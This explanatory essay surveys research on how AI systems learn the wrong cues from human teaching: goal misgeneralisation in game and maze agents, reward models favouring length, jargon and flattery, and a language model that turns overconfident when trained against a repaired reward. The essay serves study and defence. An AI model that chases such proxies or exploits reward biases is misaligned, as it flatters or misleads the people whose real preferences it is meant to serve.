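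The teachers chose simpler necklaces than random choice would produce, and simpler than those from a model that picks necklaces to rule out other sets. The model that best fit their choices combined ruling out other sets with a tendency to lay out the patterns one after another from the left. When 295 other people tried to recover the patterns, they did best with necklaces made by people, but still found only about one pattern in three. A simulated learner that knew every possible set did only slightly better, so one necklace contained little more usable information. The advantage of the human examples may come partly from shared habits such as reading from left to right, and a machine without those habits would presumably lose that part of the advantage.

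These teachers had to include all three patterns, so they could simplify but not misstate. Ham, Arumugam and colleagues, in *Rational Teachers Should 'Lie' to Bounded Students*, a 2026 conference paper, ask when a teacher should say something false. Schools teach that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, which isn't true on a curved surface. In their simulation, the truth is flat geometry, ball-like geometry or a general geometry that allows both and more. The teacher can say that the angles add up to 180 degrees, to more or to less. She minimises

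λ · (expected cost of the learner's mistakes) + (information the learner must take in),

where a small λ stands for a learner who can take in little. The researchers set the costs so that oversimplifying is fairly cheap. For example, believing that space is flat when it is ball-like costs 0.5, while the reverse costs 2.

When λ is small, the teacher has to say nearly the same thing whatever the truth is, so she picks the sentence that does the least harm on average. For a learner who begins undecided and takes each sentence literally, the average harm is 0.58 for "180 degrees", 0.98 for "more" and 1.33 for "less". She therefore says "180 degrees" even when the geometry is ball-like and the sentence is false. As λ grows, she goes back to true sentences. Under the standard model of teaching, she would never choose a false one. The result depends on harm values that the researchers chose, and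 they have not yet tested it on people.

If people treat robots this way, a robot can learn exactly what it was taught and still be wrong about what its teacher wants. Suppose the owner of the robot arm doesn't mind the mug passing over her laptop when the lid is closed, but doubts that the robot can learn the exception. She may teach it always to avoid the laptop, or just to keep to the left half of the table. She is then deliberately teaching a substitute for the cue she cares about. If she would have taught the same substitute whatever her exact wishes were, the lesson gives the robot little evidence about them.

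### Asking people which features they meant

The most direct test would ask people which features they meant their demonstrations to convey, then compare their answers with what a person or machine learned from those demonstrations. A short search found no study that did both. Aboody and colleagues knew the intended cue because they had assigned it, and Bobu and colleagues likewise told people what to correct about the robot arm.

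Merker and colleagues give a reason why a demonstration may not show all the features a person means. In their model, she follows a path τ with probability proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ measures feature i along the path, θᵢ is how much she cares about it, and βᵢ is how reliably her demonstrations reflect it. As with a single β, the robot can learn only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ. If the product for the laptop is zero, she may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy keeping the mug level to attend to it. People in their study who focused on one feature became less careful about the others, so a person may be unable to show everything she means in one demonstration.

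Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, come closer to a direct measurement because they ask people whether a feature matters. For example, a robot trained on ceramic and metal mugs might crash when a user asks it to fetch a glass one. The user then demonstrates what it should have done. A program searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot act as she did, such as replacing the glass mug with a ceramic one. She sees the result and says whether the material should matter. If she says it shouldn't, the program copies her demonstration with every other material available to it and trains the robot on the copies.

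The machine, rather than the person, brings up a feature that might never have occurred to her, and she only has to rule it out. In one of the test environments, objects come in 81 colours, so the answer "colour doesn't matter" could turn one demonstration into 81. People identified irrelevant features significantly more accurately when they saw such altered scenes, and the robot needed fewer demonstrations. But the researchers had assigned the goals in most of the tests, and the program can ask only about features on a list someone drew up beforehand.

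People also say what they mean without being asked. In *Multimodal Robot Programming by Demonstration* (2023), participants talked while guiding a robot through six tasks, such as pouring and stacking. They described their actions in terms of the objects involved and warned of things to avoid, such as hitting the table with the gripper. Researchers could compare such remarks with the features a robot learns from the same movements.

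## Which cues do artificial learners take up?

To test whether machines learn features their teachers never thought of, researchers often train a system on examples where two features always occur together, then separate the features and see which one the system follows.

### Agents trained by reward

In the best-known example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a video game level. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), when the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

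Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that in a new situation the agent acts competently but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for collecting coins. But in training, the coin and the end of the level predicted the reward equally well, so cue validity can't explain why the agent learned one and not the other.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) investigated what determines which of several equally good cues an agent follows. They trained neural networks to move through small mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agents earned one point for reaching it and lost a tenth of a point for every other step. Twelve agents learned one object each and 96 learned one object and then another, for a total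 of 108 training sequences. Another 190 sequences also put a worthless object in the maze. Each agent then played 100 rounds with each of 276 pairs of objects, some with colours and shapes that had never been goals.

Training did not require agents to prefer some of these objects consistently over others, but their choices were orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed noisily rational choice. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

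Agents generally followed shape more than colour. An agent trained on red crosses went for crosses much more than for red things. Crosses were unusually easy to learn, though. An agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and only weakly diamonds. Black was the weakest feature, probably because the walls of the maze were also black. Since colour and shape were equally reliable during training, these differences must come from how readily the network learns each feature.

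An agent's earlier training also affected its preferences. Agents that learned blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. Agents that learned red diamonds and then red crosses came to prefer red even more, but their preference for crosses was much weaker than that of agents that had learned only red crosses.

Psychologists know this last effect, called blocking, from experiments on animals. A rat that has learned to expect a shock after a tone learns little about a light that later comes on with the tone before the shock. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking in 1972 by assuming that animals learn from surprise. Once the tone predicts the shock, the shock no longer surprises the rat, so it has nothing to learn from the light.

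Brown and Young built a similar idea into a model of their agents. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the goal's value v until it reaches a ceiling, which their data put at 1.43. Each feature's value then changes by

(1.43 − v) · K(feature, goal) / K(goal, goal).

The first factor is what remains to learn, which corresponds to surprise. K measures how strongly learning about one thing carries over to another, and a feature that the network learns quickly has a high K with itself. The fitted figures are 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. If all values start at zero and each stage runs until the values settle, the fitted numbers give:

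| Training | Value of red | Value of crosses | Value of diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

An agent that has learned red diamonds already gives a red cross a value of 0.60, mostly because it is red, so the second stage adds only 0.83 instead of 1.43, and crosses gain less. In this calculation, the agent should still pick a red diamond (value 1.67) slightly more often than a red cross (value 1.43), even though red crosses are its latest goal. It was never taught to choose between them, because no maze in the second stage contained both.

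With 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, the model predicted the preferred object in 88% of pairs that were not near-ties. This fell to 79% when Brown and Young disregarded rounds in which the agent reached neither object. When they fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, its predictions for agents trained in two stages had about half the error of a uniform guess. The order of the stages mattered less than the example suggests, since a version of the model that ignored the order did almost as well. A version that ignored the first stage did clearly worse.

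These results come from one kind of network and one training algorithm, with a single run for each sequence, so the ranking of shape over colour may not hold elsewhere. Blocking is more likely to generalise, because other researchers have found that easily learned features suppress the learning of others in different networks. For example, a robot arm that had already learned to keep to the left half of the table might learn little about a laptop that always stood on the right.

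### Training in the situations that expose a wrong goal

Separating the features during training gives the agent an incentive to learn the right one, but situations that separate them are hard to find. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze, where the cheese is usually in the top left corner.

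Suppose a simulated mouse is trained to find cheese, the cheese is in the corner in 999 of 1,000 mazes, and a perfect run scores 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. Training rarely finds the best behaviour, and if it stops within 0.001 of the best score, it may produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in general, whenever the share of mazes that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one is no larger than training's margin of error, some agent within that margin will pursue the wrong goal once deployed.

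Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that a second program choose the mazes. It looks for mazes where the agent's regret is highest, meaning its score falls furthest short of the best possible score. The mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is somewhere else, so it keeps getting those mazes until it learns to follow the cheese. They prove that if training brings the agent's worst-case regret within some margin of the minimum, the agent's score will also stay within that margin of the best possible score in any later mix of the same mazes.

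In their experiments, existing methods of this kind resisted goal misgeneralisation better than standard training but sometimes failed, and more advanced methods failed less often. The proof assumes that the revealing mazes are available and that the reward is correct in them. A game can supply both, but a robot that learns what its owner wants has no such reward. A program could move the laptop around in simulation, but someone would still have to tell the robot which paths are good in each new arrangement.

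### What reward models learn from raters

Companies that train language models on human feedback face this problem on a large scale. They first train a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of answers to score answers as people would, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. If the reward model relies on a spurious cue, one that goes with good answers in the data but isn't what people meant, the language model learns to produce more of it.

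Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured this for five cues: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite an answer with more of one cue, then to rewrite the result with less of it. This gave them a pair of answers that differed mainly in that cue. For instance, one answer says that exercise helps the heart and reduces stress, and the other makes the same points at several times the length. For each cue, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Judging vagueness took expertise, so three of the paper's authors did it.

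Four reward models differed from the human majority on an average of 39.4% of pairs. Some conflict is unavoidable because people disagree with one another. After the researchers dropped ties and split votes, about 22% of individual human judgements still differed from the majority.

The results also varied widely between cues. The models picked the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and people did so in 34%. For jargon, the figures were 48% for models and 21% for people. But both picked the list about nine times in ten, and they conflicted in only 13% of those pairs. The models picked the flattering answer slightly less often than people did but conflicted with them in 41% of pairs, which shows that a model can favour a cue about as often as people do, but in different pairs.

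Across all the pairs, the correlation between having more of a cue and winning averaged +0.36 for the model and −0.12 for people, so more of a cue tended to help an answer with the model and hurt it slightly with people. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three language models as judges, including GPT-4o. These judges picked the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about half for people.

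To find out where the reward models had learned this, the researchers examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train them. When only one of two answers contained a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. These percentages are calculated like cue validity, but against people's choices instead of a known right answer. In the controlled pairs, however, people usually rejected the answer with jargon. Jargon probably accompanies real expertise in ordinary answers, and the rewriting separated the two.

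In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the best available, and still found biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence. They also found new biases towards the style of particular language models and the order of the answers.

### Copied, exaggerated and easily detected cues

Brunswik's lens model separates how well a cue predicts the truth from how much a judge relies on it. A reward model learns to judge from human raters' choices, so the raters and the reward model can each give a cue the wrong weight. The reward model may copy a cue that raters used but would not endorse, exaggerate a weak tendency in their choices, or rely on a cue because its network detects it easily.

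Length in legal writing may be a copied cue. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to compare answers to 30 legal tasks. They had instructed a language model to write the answers at three levels of quality, and the lawyers preferred the better answer 67% of the time. But better answers also tended to be longer. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers rewrote the worse answer to reverse which of the two was longer. Assuming that extra length helps a good answer as much as a lack of it hurts, they estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' preference above chance.

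Yang and colleagues warn that this isn't necessarily a bias, since a careful legal answer may need more words to cover unusual cases. The share also depends on the data. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) studied a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot answers and found that length and other features had weak effects on their own but mattered in combination.

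Research on human cue selection predicts copied cues fairly well. People rely on fewer cues when information takes more effort to gather. Reading two legal memos takes minutes, but anyone can see at a glance which is longer. The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, compared with 4.7 minutes to score one answer with a checklist, and Yang and colleagues suspect that comparisons were faster partly because the lawyers used shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer. Neither this research nor the lawyers' choices show whether they would reject length as a reason if someone pointed it out to them, so a researcher would have to ask them.

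Jargon looks more like an exaggerated cue, since raters barely favoured it in the training data and rejected it when it stood alone, but the models chose it more than twice as often as people did. Part of the exaggeration may come from how people use reward models. Suppose a model has learned the raters' preference for lists exactly. It gives a list a bonus of

ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64,

which under noisily rational choice means that the list wins 65.5% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. But whoever uses the model normally takes the answer with the higher score, and then the list wins every time. The bonus for jargon would be only 0.18, and jargon would still win every time. Real answers are never exactly equal, so the effect is weaker in practice, but a language model in training can collect even a small bonus in answer after answer.

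Studies of human choice don't predict this exaggeration, because it happens after the raters have finished choosing, but they do provide the baseline for detecting it. Bharadwaj and colleagues could tell that the models relied too much on jargon only because they had measured how much people rely on it when nothing else differs.

In the mazes, a network used easily detected cues over others, and something similar happens with text. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied networks that judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. In the training data, some patterns go with particular answers, as the word "never" does with contradictions. To test whether a network used such a pattern, they edited it out of the sentences without changing their meaning and checked whether the network's answer changed. Of ten patterns, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, though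 both networks had learned from the same data. In a separate test with film reviews, the data contained such patterns, but the researchers found none that the network used.

Two networks can learn different cues from the same choices, so studying the people who made those choices is not enough to fully predict what a network will learn. Researchers have to test the network to find out which cues it learns quickly. Once they know, Rescorla and Wagner's work helps predict how cues compete.

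### Repairing a reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the five biases with new training examples. They took comparisons in which neither answer had the cue and asked GPT-4o to add it to the answer that raters had rejected. The model then trained on 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each cue, in which the answer with more of the cue always lost. The changes, in percentage points, were:

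| Cue | How often the model picks the answer with more of it | Conflicts with the human majority | 95% interval for conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average conflict fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the models did about as well as before on a standard test of reward models. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon were clearly larger than chance would produce. For length, the models picked the longer answer much less often, but their choices still differed from people's on nearly as many pairs as before.

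The slight increase for lists may be chance, but the method could also explain it. The new pairs teach the model that a cue is bad, but the aim is usually to teach it that the cue doesn't matter. That is harmless for vagueness, which people mostly dislike, but it may not be for lists, which people had liked.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains why collecting more ordinary comparisons doesn't stop a model from learning a spurious cue. The model can learn the cue because it predicts the raters' choices directly, or because it accompanies a feature that does. Both correlations come from how people or companies collected the data, so a larger sample has them too. Ties avoid this problem because they are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the spurious cue, and each answer is labeled the winner half the time in the training data. The cue therefore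 doesn't predict the choice or accompany a difference in quality.

Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already gives both answers the same score. Moya and colleagues selected the ties that their theory predicted would help most, and these reduced reliance on spurious cues about as much as a larger random set did. They produce a tie by changing the cue in an existing answer, so someone must first suspect that the cue is spurious.

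A repair can also shift a language model's behaviour from one spurious cue to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model and subtracted points for every hundred tokens it wrote. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. The model got fewer open-ended factual questions right, though its multiple-choice score stayed the same. The same training without the length penalty left its confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the harm.

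A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward model gives 1 point for each standard deviation of extra length and 0.5 points for each of extra confidence. In the language model's original answers, longer ones contain more hedging, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. The usual training objective rewards high scores but penalises the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. If both features follow bell curves and the penalty has strength 1, then

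shift in a feature = its own points + correlation × the other feature's points.

Length then rises by 1 − 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75, and confidence by 0.5 − 0.5 · 1 = 0. If a designer removes the reward for length, length falls by 0.25 and confidence rises by 0.5. The reward for confidence is the same in both cases, but in the first case the reward for length cancels its effect.

Testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers would miss this. The test would show that the points for length were gone and the points for confidence were still 0.5. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on fixed answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer. They surveyed 30 published repairs and found that no report included the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart.

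They recommend using the repaired reward model to train language models, or to select the best of many answers, and then checking whether the resulting answers have changed in length, confidence and flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested their repair only on fixed answers. It clearly reduced the reward models' bias toward jargon and vagueness, but we don't know what a language model trained against the repaired models would do instead.

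### What language models assume about people

Language models also interpret people's choices for other systems. In Hwang and colleagues' method, for example, GPT-5 infers why the path a person shows a robot differs from the shortest one. If it treats every bend as deliberate, the robot may learn a preference from an accidental slip of the person's hand.

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of several models, including GPT-4o, with a large set of human decisions. The models predicted that people would choose more rationally than they do. For instance, a 55% chance of $100 is worth $55 on average, so someone choosing purely by average payoff would prefer it to a certain $50, but many people would take the $50.

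A learner that overestimates people's rationality interprets their mistakes as preferences. Setting β too high, the error Ghosal and colleagues warned against, has much the same effect.

However, when the models had to infer from someone's choices what she wanted, their inferences closely matched people's. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models share a human expectation that others will act rationally. A person who checks a language model's interpretation of someone's choices may therefore miss mistakes that she would have made herself.

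The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer work mostly examines how models make their own choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), for example, finds that models that reason before answering maximise expected gains unless the task includes instructions to do otherwise.

In experiments by Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), larger and more advanced models made more human-like choices in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. Neither result shows how a model predicts other people will behave, so we don't know whether current models still overestimate how rational people are.

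A model can also make the same choices as people while using cues differently. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 language models choose between a standard and a premium version of everyday products. Some questions presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. Every model picked the premium version more often when it was a treat, as people do. According to the theory of human choice the researchers used, people do this because they pay more attention to quality and less to price when they are in the mood for a treat. The researchers could test for these two changes in ten of the models, with five kinds of wording each. Only 26% of the combinations of model and wording showed both changes, and 12% showed the opposite of both. No people answered these questions, so the comparison with people depends on the theory being right.

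This matters if a language model replaces human raters. Its choices could match theirs on most ordinary pairs even if it weighted price and quality differently, but they would differ when prices or quality moved outside the usual range.

Language models may be more useful for suggesting which cues a person could have used. Two options can differ in thousands of ways, most of them irrelevant to the choice, and *From Weights to Words* (2026) reports that language models can generate sensible reasons for an observed choice. Using such reasons improved preference learning in two experiments, one with 450 people on moral dilemmas and one with 449 on films. But a sensible reason may not be the real one. If a rater picked an answer because it was longer, a language model biased toward good reasons may attribute her choice to the answer's thoroughness.
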